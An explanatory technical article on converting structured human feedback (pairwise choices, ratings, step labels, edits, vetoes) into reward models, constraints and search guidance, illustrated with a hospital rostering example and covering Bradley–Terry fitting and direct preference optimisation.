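# Turning structured human feedback into reward models, constraints and search guidance for AI problem solving

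## From a person's judgement to a change in what the AI does

Structured human feedback is what people tell an AI system about its proposed answers, in a form that makes clear what each remark refers to. Examples include choosing between two plans, scoring a plan on a named criterion, marking a faulty step, and editing or vetoing a draft. "I don't love this" is also feedback, but it doesn't specify what to change. The methods for using structured feedback come from machine learning, operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) and the study of how people make decisions. They all address how software can turn a handful of human judgements into better proposals.

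A *candidate solution* is an answer, plan, program or design that the AI system proposes and that a person or program can judge. The *policy* is the model or procedure that produces candidate solutions. An *operator* is a person whose feedback guides the system, whether a paid rater, a domain expert or an end user. *Utility* is a number for how good an operator considers a solution. Nobody observes utility directly, and most operators could not write theirs down, so the system has to infer it from feedback.

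### The loop

In each cycle, the system proposes candidate solutions, an operator judges some of them, and software converts the judgements into a change in the system that alters its next proposals.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They withheld the true reward and trained the program on rewards predicted from a person's choices. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy controlled a simulated robot and adjusted itself to earn more predicted reward. A person watched pairs of clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A third process repeatedly refitted the reward predictor to all the choices so far and passed the new version to the policy. After 900 comparisons,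 which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which nobody had an obvious reward formula.

The judging has to continue while the system learns. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, using simulated judgements. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on for ever. The early comparisons covered only a beginner's play, so the predictor had learned little about the situations the policy reached later.

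An invented example makes the conversion step concrete. An AI system drafts rosters for the nurses on a hospital ward. Roster A needs 20 hours of overtime and refuses 5 leave requests. Roster B needs 40 hours of overtime and refuses 1. The system starts with a penalty of 1 point per ten hours of overtime and 0.4 per refusal, so the scores are:

- Roster A: −(2 × 1 + 5 × 0.4) = −4.0
- Roster B: −(4 × 1 + 1 × 0.4) = −4.4

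Roster A scores better than roster B by 0.4. Whatever its score, a roster must also give every nurse 11 hours' rest between shifts. Suppose the ward manager looks at both rosters and prefers B, contrary to the scores. Which part of the system should then change?

### Three things a judgement can become

*A Framework for Designing and Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Optimization Systems* (Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens, 2005) points out that professionals who use scheduling software often have knowledge that the software lacks. Their judgements can supply constraints missing from its model, preferences missing from its objective, or suggestions, based on experience, about where to look for good solutions.

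The judgement can go into a *reward model*, a learned function that estimates utility and scores solutions no person has seen. For the rosters, this model could consist of just the two penalties. If the manager chose B because a refusal is worse than its penalty of 0.4 reflects, the system can raise that number. With a refusal penalty of *w*, A's total penalty is 2 + 5*w* and B's is 4 + *w*, so B scores better once *w* passes 0.5. The change also affects every later roster, because the system scores them all with the same weights. Larger reward models are neural networks, which engineers commonly fit to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two solutions' scores into the probability that one wins the comparison. A judgement is hard to remove from such a network because no single number holds it, whereas anyone can set a penalty back to 0.4.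 An engineer has to delete the comparison from the stored data, refit the network, and retrain any policy that learned from the old scores.

The manager may instead have rejected A because it leaves a newly qualified nurse alone on a night shift. In that case, the right conversion is a constraint, and no adjustment to the overtime penalty can replace it. A *hard constraint* is a condition that a solution must meet to count as valid, such as the 11 hours' rest. A *soft constraint* lowers the score of a solution that violates it without ruling the solution out. People can read an explicit constraint, and they can delete it about as easily as they added it. But the manager never sees the rosters that a hard constraint removes, including some the manager would have accepted.

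One conversation often yields both preferences and constraints. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a trip planner in which a language model turns a vague wish, such as culture over shopping, into points for each sight, perhaps 5 for a museum and 1 for a market. Users enter the limit on total travel time themselves, since they usually know it, and this becomes a constraint. A conventional solver computes a route, the user reviews it and gives more feedback, and the solver runs again. In tests, the routes kept closer to the time limit than those participants made with ordinary tools or by prompting a language model.

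The remaining possibility is *search guidance*, human input that changes which candidate solutions the system generates or explores next without changing the standard of quality. An example is "Try moving the weekend shifts first." *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) describes a test in which scripted requests alternated over 15 rounds between asking for designs that raise one objective and designs that raise another. The proposals clustered in the area each request asked for. Such guidance hardly needs undoing, because the next request replaces it and the score and rules stay the same. However, whatever the search skipped stays unexplored.

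Many tools accept only a narrow range of these judgements. *Classification of Human Enrichment and Refinement in Interactive Optimization* (Zhang, Pazour and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 28 papers on systems that let people correct the formulation of a problem, excluding systems in which people only help the search. In 21 of the papers, the person adjusted values within a fixed formulation, such as the weight on an objective, but did not change its structure by adding a constraint or a new objective. With such a tool, a ward manager would have to express the worry about the new nurse by adjusting the overtime penalty. In all 28 systems, people answered the same type of question every time.

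The manager's choice of B alone does not show which conversion is right. Suppose the real trouble with A was that it refused one request, from a nurse with a hospital appointment. A system that raises the penalty for all refusals will reproduce the manager's choice, but it will then pay for overtime every month to avoid refusals that nobody minds. Checking the system against the manager's recorded choice would not catch this mistake.

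### When the loop is worth running

Some problems don't need structured human feedback. *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) excludes simple problems, and also complex ones with a full specification that a program can check, such as Go and chess. It also excludes jobs like clearing an inbox after a holiday, where a person stays in charge and hands out small tasks. Lambert makes a similar distinction in *Lecture 8* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Correctness is already defined for a mathematical answer or a software test, and developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as when judging which of two poems is better.

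The experiments by Christiano and colleagues give some idea of what human preferences add when a good score already exists. On simulated robot tasks, a policy trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. On Atari games, the method often fell short of ordinary training on the game score. The driving game Enduro was one exception. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which the game's own score did not, and the policy that learned from them did better than the comparable one that learned from the score. Human judgement can therefore help even where the goal is explicit, by marking progress along the way, but in most of these tests it was used to recover a score that a program could already compute.

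The roster problem is mixed, as most practical problems probably are. A short program can check the 11 hours' rest, so asking the manager to vote on it would waste the manager's time. No program can work out how many hours of overtime a refused holiday is worth, so somebody has to judge that.

People may also be unable to state the goal until they have seen some attempts at it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues noted that modellers may forget a specialised requirement until they see a "solution" that violates it. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested how much conversation helps. The task, drawn from San Francisco's schools, was to assign each of ten schools to one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. Language models played the principals, parents and officials, each with an internal utility function and its own way of talking, in nearly 3,500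 conversations with AI agents that could build and solve scheduling models. Conversation led to the schedule with the highest utility 65% of the time. A single exchange did so 17% of the time, even when the simulated stakeholder tried to say everything relevant at the outset.

That is a big gap, though no real principal took part. The simulated stakeholders also had their utility functions before the conversation began, so the result is about how hard it is to elicit existing preferences. Real people may still be forming their preferences during the conversation.

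### Where the methods came from

Researchers in decision aiding, a branch of operations research, have worked on that assumption for decades. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) describes the field's procedure as three steps that repeat in interactive use: get preference information from the decision maker, build a model from it, and use the model to recommend something. A method from 1982 already fitted a value function to pairwise comparisons. Practitioners in this field hold that the process helps to form the person's preferences, which don't exist fully formed beforehand. In interactive evolutionary computation, which Takagi reviewed in 2001, a genetic algorithm searches by breeding a population of designs, and a person's evaluations decide which ones reproduce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann,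 Weng and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early reinforcement learning systems of this kind learned from rewards that people gave directly. Two groups independently proposed learning from qualitative preferences in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in 2017, and developers of language models later used it to train systems such as ChatGPT.

### A formal picture

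Dutta and colleagues combine these ideas in a framework for an expert and an AI agent who build a solution jointly. It starts with a space of candidate solutions, which may be incomplete. The space has several levels of abstraction, *X*₀, *X*₁ and so on, each more detailed than the one before. A mapping takes every detailed candidate to the coarser one it realises. Many programs can realise the same design, so moving to a more detailed level always involves some arbitrary choice.

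A hidden utility *U*ₜ(*x*) assigns a value to each candidate *x* in this space at time *t*. The function changes as the expert and the agent revise what they are after. It also incorporates the agent's suggestions about what to want, so an agent could influence the goal itself. Utility may have several components, such as a program's running time and memory use, which an aggregation rule combines into one number. Hard constraints, such as the requirement that a program compile, determine whether a candidate is valid. Soft constraints, such as a preference for short code, make valid candidates more or less attractive. Dutta and colleagues do not apply the boundary strictly, and allow a broken program some utility if the expert could easily repair it.

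The agent only ever has an estimate of *U*ₜ, written *Û*ₜ, so it must both find a candidate that scores well on the estimate and improve the estimate. At each step it consults its record of the work so far, then either modifies the current candidate or asks the expert a question.

The framework also gives coarse candidates a utility, which it derives from the detailed candidates below them. For example, a weekly pattern might fix how many nurses work each shift without naming them. If the aggregation rule is "take the best", the pattern is worth as much as the best roster that fits it. If the rule is "take the average", a pattern with one excellent roster and a thousand poor ones has low utility. A manager who rejects the pattern rules out all its rosters with one judgement, which is why early, high-level feedback is attractive.

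Dutta and colleagues illustrate the framework with a request for Python software that simulates a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. The agent first writes two specifications in plain language, each a list of modules. The user picks one, deletes its utilities and configuration modules, and adds a module for error handling and logging. A language model then writes down the preferences it infers from these actions, the agent drafts two new specifications, and the user chooses again. From the chosen specification, the agent generates four diagrams in UML, a standard notation for the parts of a program and how they connect. A language model compares the diagrams in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until two remain. The agent turns each into a Python program, and the user runs both and says which is better.

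Fourteen doctoral students compared sessions of this kind with sessions using GPT-4 Turbo alone, and 12 judged the staged version more suitable for software development. This evidence is thin because it concerns a single programming problem, and Dutta and colleagues present it as a demonstration without claiming that it is rigorous. They also complain that GPT-4 Turbo ignored explicit instructions and broke working code while fixing something else, but these complaints concern a model from 2023 and are now out of date.

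Some of the inferred preferences restate what the user did, such as leaving out the utilities module. Another, that the user likes a detailed, modular design, is based only on the user picking one specification over the other. That may be correct, or the user may just have liked one module in the chosen specification. The language model that ran the tournament used this list, so a guess based on one choice may have helped eliminate two of the four diagrams before the user saw any code.

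## Choosing what kind of feedback to ask for

The ward manager's preference for roster B had several possible explanations, and a different question might have shown which was right. A score for how roster A handled leave would have pointed to the refusals. If asked to edit A, the manager might have moved the newly qualified nurse off the night shift. Operators have limited time, so it helps to know what each format reveals, how much effort it takes and how it can mislead.

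### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

People are usually asked to choose between two answers. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains language models on preferences uses pairs reduced to a winner and a loser, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Judging two answers is far easier than writing a good one, but the preferred answer may still not be good enough. The manager, for example, may find both rosters unacceptable.

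A ranking of *m* solutions contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairwise choices, so ranking six rosters gives fifteen. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) notes that ranking becomes mentally demanding as the list grows. Those collecting feedback often ask people only to pick the few best and worst solutions, or to sort the solutions into tiers.

Rankings can also show that the score has the wrong form. Suppose roster C has 30 hours of overtime and 3 refusals, halfway between A and B on both counts. Its score is then the average of A's and B's, so it can tie with them but can't beat both. If the manager ranks C first, no choice of penalties can reproduce that ranking. The system needs a different kind of score, perhaps one in which each extra block of overtime adds a larger penalty than the last.

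An overall rating shows whether a solution is good enough. If A gets 2 out of 5 and B gets 4, the ward can probably use B. Its main weakness is that people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three kinds of painting, to judge 150 works. The specialists scored the works from 1 to 5 and, after two days' rest, compared pairs. One specialist's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across specialists, even though everyone had reference paintings for each score.

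The specialists' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than when they came from ratings. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all judges produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the comparisons took 108 hours of expert time, while the ratings took 7. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, so a much smaller set of comparisons might have been enough. The specialists also made the comparisons after the ratings, when they already knew the paintings, which may have increased their agreement.

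Zhao and colleagues combined the two formats, using paintings with closely matching ratings as fixed points on the scale and comparisons to order the rest. The fixed points reduced the average difference between two standard methods of turning comparisons into scores from 0.28 to 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

Better agreement between judges does not guarantee a better reward model. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) collected ratings and preferences for the same pairs of AI answers and trained reward models from the same base model. They tested these on RewardBench, which has 2,985 choices between a better and a worse answer. The best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0, and the best trained on preferences alone scored 92.7. The preference model's training data included how strongly people preferred the winner, and without that information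 it scored 91.5. Training on ratings first and then on preferences gave 93.7.

These gaps are small, and the test has since lost much of its value. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stopped relying on it in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, partly because the top models exceeded 95%. More usefully, the earlier data showed that raters had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score, so the ratings had missed a difference that people could see.

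Discarding the strength of a preference does not always make a model much less accurate. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) describes a test on photograph captions in which researchers reduced average ratings to winners and losers. The rank correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings fell only from 0.887 to 0.880.

### Feedback on part of a solution

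Scores per criterion help to locate a problem. If the manager gives A a 4 for overtime and a 1 for leave, the scores show that the problem is with leave. They don't show how many hours of overtime one refusal is worth, so the system needs an overall choice as well. The manager also has nowhere to record the worry about the new nurse if no criterion covers supervision. Extra criteria didn't make NVIDIA's reward model more accurate either, as it scored 92.4 on RewardBench when trained on five criteria and 93.0 when trained on helpfulness alone.

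A label on a single step is more precise still. If the AI fills the roster shift by shift, the manager can mark the assignment that left the new nurse alone on Thursday night. But the cause may be an earlier decision, such as giving the only experienced nurse Thursday off. The system would then learn to avoid the marked assignment instead of the decision that caused the problem.

The best-known step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on steps in mathematical solutions, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* cites their work as evidence that supervising intermediate steps improves generalisation. Researchers have since extended the idea to AI agents, where each use of a software tool can be labelled. In mathematics and programming, people no longer need to supply many of these labels. Those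 in the later Math-Shepherd dataset were generated automatically, and software tests or formal proof checkers can verify some work directly. In the ward example, a person still has to judge whether the new nurse can cope alone.

Wu and colleagues applied a similar idea to written answers in 2023, with labels on individual stretches of text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues asked four people to compare long answers, highlight passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons from a list. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. Most of the time probably went into reading, which a plain choice also requires.

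A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained a model to prefer each revision to the version before it. In human comparisons, the trained model scored 1634 on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, while a model trained on plain choices scored 1465. That 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of head-to-head comparisons, but the test used only 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points. The rewriting, as well as the labels, contributed to the gain.

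The same raters agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but their agreement on exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that raters didn't have to mark every fault, so those who marked different passages might still have agreed with one another's marks. For the same reason, an unmarked passage is weak evidence that a rater approved of it.

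A written comment can supply information the designers didn't think to ask for. For example, a manager's comment "Don't leave the new nurse alone at night" gives the system a rule that it might need many comparisons to infer. But the rule is vague, because the manager hasn't said when a nurse stops being new.

Comments don't automatically improve predictions. NVIDIA's researchers trained a model to write out raters' reasons before choosing an answer, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained on the choices alone. In the HelpSteer3 data, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* found that plain choices held most of the information needed to recover the group's preference. This is partly because the quantity to recover was itself a preference. Comments were more useful for explaining disagreements and directing specific improvements,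 and they need their own training methods.

### Edits, demonstrations and vetoes

With a direct edit, the operator shows a specific improvement. If the manager turns A into C by adding ten hours of overtime so that two more nurses get their leave, the edit shows both the benefit and the extra overtime the manager accepted to get it. Editing takes more effort than marking a fault, and people may stop at the first acceptable repair. They may leave a part unchanged because it is good or because they didn't check it.

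To give a demonstration, the manager writes a whole roster. This can reveal requirements that nobody has stated, but Kaufmann and colleagues list several problems. Someone has to be able to produce a good example, different goals can explain the same behaviour, and a system that learns from examples struggles to outperform the person who gave them. People also don't always demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. The manager may repeat a four-week pattern only because it is easy to write by hand, and the system could wrongly learn the pattern as a preference.

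A veto is quick to give and clearly rejects one solution. But without a reason, it doesn't show whether the problem with roster A was the lone night shifts, the refused hospital appointments or something else. Turning a veto into a constraint therefore usually takes a follow-up question.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

These formats look very different, but one mathematical account covers many of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each act of feedback as a choice from a set of options. People tend to choose options with higher utility but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of choosing option *c* is:

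P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / Σ exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*′)))

The sum runs over every option *c*′ in the set *C*. The function *r* gives the utility of a solution, and *ψ* maps an option to the solution or range of solutions it stands for. In a comparison, the options are themselves solutions, so *ψ* maps each one to itself. *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When *β* is zero the choice is random, and when it is large the person almost always picks the best option.

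Take the choice of B over A, with *β* = 1, and consider two possible refusal penalties, 0.4 and 1. The original penalty of 0.4 gave scores of −4.0 for A and −4.4 for B, so the probability of choosing B is:

exp(−4.4) / (exp(−4.0) + exp(−4.4)) = 40%

With a penalty of 1, the scores are −7 and −5, and the probability of choosing B is 88%. If the system assigned the two penalties equal probability beforehand, it should now assign 69% to the higher one. With a more reliable manager, at *β* = 5, that probability would be 89%. If the manager were perfectly reliable, the choice would become a strict condition that the penalty is at least 0.5.

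An edit is harder to interpret because nobody listed the options. Suppose the manager changes A into C, and the only alternative was to leave A unchanged. With *β* = 1, the probability of the edit is 45% if the penalty is 0.4 and 73% if the penalty is 1. A system that starts with even odds on the two penalties should then assign a 62% probability to the higher one.

Now suppose the manager could also have turned A into B. With all three options available, the probability of stopping at C is 33% under the lower penalty and 24% under the higher one. The system should now assign the higher penalty a probability of only 43%, since a manager who minded refusals that much would probably have continued to B. The same edit can therefore be evidence for or against the higher penalty, depending on what else the manager considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about unseen options can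 worsen the estimate of the goal.

The account also clarifies what vetoes and comments mean. In robotics, pressing the off switch is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue. Vetoing a roster similarly implies that it is worse than whatever the ward would do without it, perhaps reusing last month's. Giving a new nurse no shifts at all would literally satisfy the instruction "Don't leave the new nurse alone at night", but a manager who wanted that would probably have said so, and the formula can account for what the manager could have said but didn't. The choice of format can also be informative, because a manager who vetoes a roster when they could have edited it may think it is beyond repair.

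### Which format teaches the system most

The best kind of feedback to ask for depends on how many judgements the system can get. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow the possible reward functions more than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration gives information only about alternatives with the same starting point, such as other rosters for the same month and staff, while a comparison can cover any two solutions. But the proof allows comparisons across the entire space of solutions, and an operator will answer only a few.

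The order can reverse for a single piece of feedback. In Jeon and colleagues' example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, one demonstration ruled out more reward functions than one comparison. They also ran experiments in which the system requested whichever format had the highest expected information gain. Demonstrations were best at the start, when the system had little information, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. The same calculation can include the operator's time.

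*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six formats on ten simulated robot and driving tasks. The formats were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Each format supplied 10,000 pieces of feedback per task. The two formats based on groups of situations usually did best, although demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Noise reduced the accuracy of rewards learned from ratings and comparisons more than those learned from group scores. Averaging the reward models from all six formats matched the best single model on one task but did no better than the average format on another.

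These results suggest that comparisons are not always the best choice. They are weaker evidence about what to ask a person, because software generated all the feedback from the true reward. It produced the group scores by averaging that reward over similar situations, which no ward manager could do. The experiment also gave each format the same number of items, regardless of how long a person would have needed to provide them. Still, it found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward only weakly predicted how well the resulting policy performed, so it makes sense to judge a format by the solutions it eventually produces.

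### Collecting judgements that remain useful

Who is competent to give feedback depends on the question. A ward manager can judge staffing risks, but the nurse with the hospital appointment knows more about the harm a refusal would do. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. The instructions given to annotators also need testing. Lambert describes a typical data contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws out much of the first few batches while the goals and method are still being worked out.

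Agreement figures can be misleading when they are calculated after filtering. In the HelpSteer2 data, three to five people judged most pairs, and their raw kappa was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest judgements for each pair, dropped pairs where those three still differed widely, and removed pairs whose average was near zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. The filtered data may be easier to learn from, but the higher kappa is a poor measure of how often people agree. Some of the discarded disagreement may reflect real differences between operators, and keeping the raw answers makes it possible to check.

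Asking a person to judge the same item twice measures their consistency. Zhao and colleagues showed each specialist 30 pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between, and the specialists gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. These match rates can help estimate *β*. If someone picks the favoured option with probability *p* on each independent attempt, two answers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so a match rate of 80% implies that *p* is about 0.89. Remembering the first answer can make people look more consistent than they are, so the gap between repeats matters.

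Operators also need a way to decline to choose. If A and B both leave the new nurse alone, a forced choice of B could be mistaken for approval. NVIDIA removed the "equally good" option to make raters look harder for differences, but 22% of the HelpSteer2 samples still averaged out to no preference. It kept an option to say that neither answer was valid. "Equally good", "both unacceptable" and "I can't judge this" mean different things, and a single skip button doesn't distinguish between them.

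Context can also affect answers. In HelpSteer3, raters from one supplier mostly gave firm judgements, while those from another mostly gave ratings close to no preference. Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in training, though the second group may also have had easier questions. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. This gap may come from the display order or from a difference in quality.

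A useful feedback record includes the person's identity or a stable code, their role, the date, the instructions, the solutions in the order shown and every available option. For an edit, it should also include the original and any alternatives on screen. Without an identity or code for each person, nobody can later test the system on people whose feedback it never used.

The following table matches common situations to formats.

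| Situation | What to ask for | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can tell which solution is better but not why | A pairwise choice, with its strength | Both solutions may be unacceptable |
| Several solutions are ready to review | The best and worst few, or quality tiers | Long lists tire people |
| The system needs to know if a solution is good enough | An overall rating, with examples of each level | People use scales differently |
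| The main criteria are clear, but the fault is not | A score per criterion and an overall choice | The list may omit something important |
| A long solution has a local fault | A mark on the step or passage | The cause may lie elsewhere, and silence isn't approval |
| The operator has an objection that no criterion covers | A written comment | The wording may be vague |
| The operator can easily repair the solution | A direct edit | Its meaning depends on the other available changes |
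| The AI can't yet produce a useful first attempt | A demonstration, followed by comparisons | The system may copy habits as if they were preferences |
| The operator would never use this solution | A veto and a short reason | A veto alone doesn't show what to avoid next time |

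## Fitting a reward model to comparisons and ratings

A stored judgement covers only the rosters the manager saw. To score the rest, the system needs a rule that links the manager's choices to something every roster has, such as hours of overtime. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry proposed independently in 1952 (*Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities*, 2026).

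### From choices to scores

Give each solution *i* a positive strength *p*ᵢ, and suppose that its chance of beating solution *j* is its share of their combined strength:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Now write each strength as exp(*r*ᵢ), so that the score *r*ᵢ can be any number, and divide the top and bottom by exp(*r*ᵢ):

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ))) = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)

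Here σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. This is the noisy-choice formula from the previous section with two options and *β* = 1.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, engineers minimise a loss, which for one comparison is:

loss = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected)

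The gradient of this loss, which gives the direction and size of each correction, is −(1 − P) times the gradient of the score difference, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Choices that the model assigned a low probability therefore cause larger corrections. A choice assigned a probability of 99% has one fiftieth of the effect of one assigned 50%.

### One update on the rosters

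Let *v* be the penalty per ten hours of overtime and *w* the penalty per refused request. Roster B has 20 more hours of overtime than A and 4 fewer refusals, so B's score minus A's is 4*w* − 2*v*. With the starting penalties of *v* = 1 and *w* = 0.4, that difference is −0.4, which gives B the 40% chance calculated earlier and A 60%.

The manager picks B. With a step size of 0.1, the update is:

- Overtime penalty: 1 − 0.1 × 0.60 × 2 = 0.88
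- Refusal penalty: 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.60 × 4 = 0.64

The difference is now 0.80 in B's favour, and the predicted chance for B rises from 40% to 69%. The loss falls from 0.91 to 0.37.

A suitable step size depends on the units. If the system counted overtime in single hours, the starting penalty would be 0.1 per hour, and the same step would change it to about −1.1, so the system would reward overtime. Engineers avoid this by putting features on similar scales before fitting.

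One comparison barely constrains the penalties. The update changed both, but the manager's choice doesn't show that overtime matters less than the system assumed. An overtime penalty of 1 and a refusal penalty of 0.70 would also give B a 69% chance of being preferred, and so would setting both to 0.40. But for a roster that avoids ten refusals and adds 80 hours of overtime, the first setting predicts a 27% chance of being preferred and the second predicts 69%. The update also raises the refusal penalty even if the manager was really objecting to the new nurse working a night shift alone.

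Repeating the step on this single comparison would never converge either. B has won every time, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, and the gap grows without limit. Common remedies are to stop early or to penalize large changes from the starting weights.

### Neural networks, ratings and ties

Somebody can list the features that matter in a roster, but nobody can do that for essays or computer programs. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard design takes a language model, which converts a text into long lists of numbers, and adds a small layer that combines the numbers for the end of the text into one score. The loss stays the same. Training usually adjusts both the language model and the added layer, so the system learns which features matter and how much each one counts.

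The choice of language model can matter more than its size. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models while building *RewardBench 2*, a test discussed below. On mathematics, those based on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those based on Llama models ten times as large. Engineers usually train a reward model on each comparison only once, so that it doesn't memorise them, but eight of the eighteen best models in this experiment were trained on them twice. A ward with thirty comparisons should probably keep its two penalties, since a large network could fit thirty choices in many different ways.

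Ratings can enter the loss in two ways. The simpler one trains the score to predict the rating itself, minimising the squared error. The other keeps the comparison loss and requires a wider gap when the ratings are further apart:

loss = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected − *m*)

If the manager rates A at 2 and B at 4, the margin *m* could be 2. The same update would then move the penalties to 0.82 and 0.77 and raise B's predicted chance to 81%. Meta used a margin for its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3, because the benefit shrank as the training data grew.

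*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes letting people answer "tie" as a third label. One simple option is to count a tie as half a win for each solution, which pulls their scores together. Discarding ties is simpler still, but it loses evidence that the two solutions are close.

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the solutions, then the best of those left, and so on. Engineers can also break a ranking into pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt, and its reward model overfitted when the team treated the resulting pairs as independent examples. The team instead averaged all the pairs from each prompt into a single update.

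With several criteria, the network can have one output for each. The ratings for overtime and leave train their own outputs, and the overall choice trains the weights that combine them. The total loss is the sum of the rating and choice losses, and someone has to decide how much each counts. If the rating losses dominate, the model may predict each rating well and still score the wrong roster higher.

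### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the same goal as ordinary training with a reward model, which is to maximise

average reward − *λ* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *π* is the new policy, *π*₀ is the starting policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities are. The number *λ* sets the price of moving away from the start. (The literature writes it as *β*, but it has nothing to do with an operator's reliability.) The best policy for this goal is:

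*π*\*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/*λ*) / *Z*

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy produces only rosters A and B, equally often, and B's score is 0.80 higher. With *λ* = 1, the best policy produces B 69% of the time. With *λ* = 0.5, it produces B 83% of the time.

DPO turns this equation round and solves it for the reward:

*r*(*x*) = *λ* log(*π*\*(*x*)/*π*₀(*x*)) + *λ* log *Z*

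Calculating *Z* would mean adding up over every possible solution, which is hopeless. But *Z* is the same for two solutions to one problem, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives:

loss = −log σ(*λ* log[*π*(chosen)/*π*₀(chosen)] − *λ* log[*π*(rejected)/*π*₀(rejected)])

A language model can compute every probability in this formula. Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward, which is implicit in the policy's probabilities, so it makes the same assumptions as the Bradley–Terry model.

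DPO training can also lower the probability of both solutions in a pair, as long as the rejected one falls further, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. The lost probability then goes to solutions that nobody compared. Online versions of DPO reduce this problem by generating new solutions during training and collecting judgements on them.

DPO and reinforcement learning usually give similar results, though Lambert reads several controlled comparisons as showing DPO slightly behind. Malik and colleagues started from a policy that averaged 54.1 across nine tests, and training it with DPO raised the average to 60.3. Reinforcement learning with most of the decent reward models scored about the same as DPO, and the best run scored higher.

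DPO is a good first choice for a team that has a fixed set of comparisons and a language model it can train. A separate reward model is better when the system must score candidates from another source. For example, if an ordinary scheduling solver produces the ward's rosters, it doesn't assign them probabilities, so DPO has nothing to train. Kaufmann and colleagues add that engineers can test a separate reward model on its own and use it to train the policy on solutions no person has labelled.

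### Where the assumptions fail

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 3 therefore doesn't show by itself that a solution is good enough. Differences are meaningful only between solutions that are connected by comparisons, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes. If the manager compares summer rosters only with other summer rosters, and winter rosters only with other winter rosters, a model with a separate score for each roster can't put the two seasons on one scale. Shared features such as overtime can make the seasons comparable, provided an hour of overtime is equally unwelcome in July and January.

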